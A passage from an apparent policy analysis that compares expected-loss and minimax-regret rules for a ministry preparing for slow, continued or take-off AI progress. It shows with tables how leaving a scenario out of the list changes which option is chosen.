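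If the ministry has a probability for each scenario, it can multiply each loss by the probability of that scenario and add up the results. With a 50% chance of slow progress, 40% of continued progress and 10% of take-off, the average loss for the trigger option is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 16, or £5.1 billion. The next table shows the average losses for three sets of probabilities.

| Chance of slow / continued / take-off | Prepare fully | Wait | Trigger | Smallest loss |
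|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 18% / 2% | 5.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 | Wait |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.1 | Trigger |
| 20% / 40% / 40% | 7.2 | 15.4 | 9.0 | Prepare fully |

Each option is best under one set of weights, so officials who agree on every loss can still reach different decisions. But they don't need to agree on every probability to choose between full preparation and the trigger. The two cost the same if progress continues, so the chance of continued progress doesn't affect the choice. Full preparation costs £3 billion more if progress is slow and £6 billion less if it takes off, so it is better whenever take-off is more than half as likely as slow progress. If the chance of continued progress is 40%, full preparation is better when the chance of take-off is above 20%. A rough judgement that take-off is "highly unlikely" on the British probability yardstick would then be enough to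 choose the trigger.

The trigger option depends on the ministry noticing the sign in time. If the ministry misses it, the loss in a take-off could reach £30 billion, the same as if it had waited. Under the middle set of weights, the trigger still beats full preparation as long as its average loss in a take-off is below £25 billion, so the ministry could miss the sign in about 64% of take-offs before full preparation became the better choice.

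Without probabilities, the ministry can compare regrets. The regret of an option in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best option in that future. Waiting has a regret of zero if progress is slow and 20 if it takes off, because the loss would then be 30 from waiting and 10 from full preparation. When nobody has credible probabilities, Manski has often recommended choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

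| Option | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Trigger | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

By this rule, the ministry should prepare fully. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely each future is, and duplicating a scenario doesn't change the result. With equal weights, the result depends on how the scenarios are counted. Weighting the three futures equally favours full preparation, with an average loss of 7 against 8 for the trigger. Weighting GO-Science's five scenarios equally gives the three futures weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the two options tie at 6.4.

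The choice under the regret rule depends on which futures are on the list. If an official leaves out a take-off as too far-fetched, the largest regrets become 5 for full preparation, 3 for waiting and 2 for the trigger, so the trigger is the best choice. Suppose instead that the official keeps the take-off and adds a stall in progress, as in the OECD's lowest scenario, with losses of 7 for full preparation, 0 for waiting and 3 for the trigger. The largest regret of full preparation rises to 7, while the trigger's stays at 6. Leaving out a stall, as GO-Science did, would therefore have changed the ministry's choice, even though nobody had assigned any probabilities.

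Dropping the slow-progress scenario, as the health department did, makes full preparation look better than it is. In the two remaining scenarios, continued progress and take-off, full preparation does at least as well as either alternative, whatever their probabilities. An official could truthfully report that it had passed every test. But with all three scenarios included, full preparation has the lowest average loss only if take-off is more than half as likely as slow progress. By removing the slow scenario, the official would have accepted that judgement without stating it, so nobody could check whether it was right.
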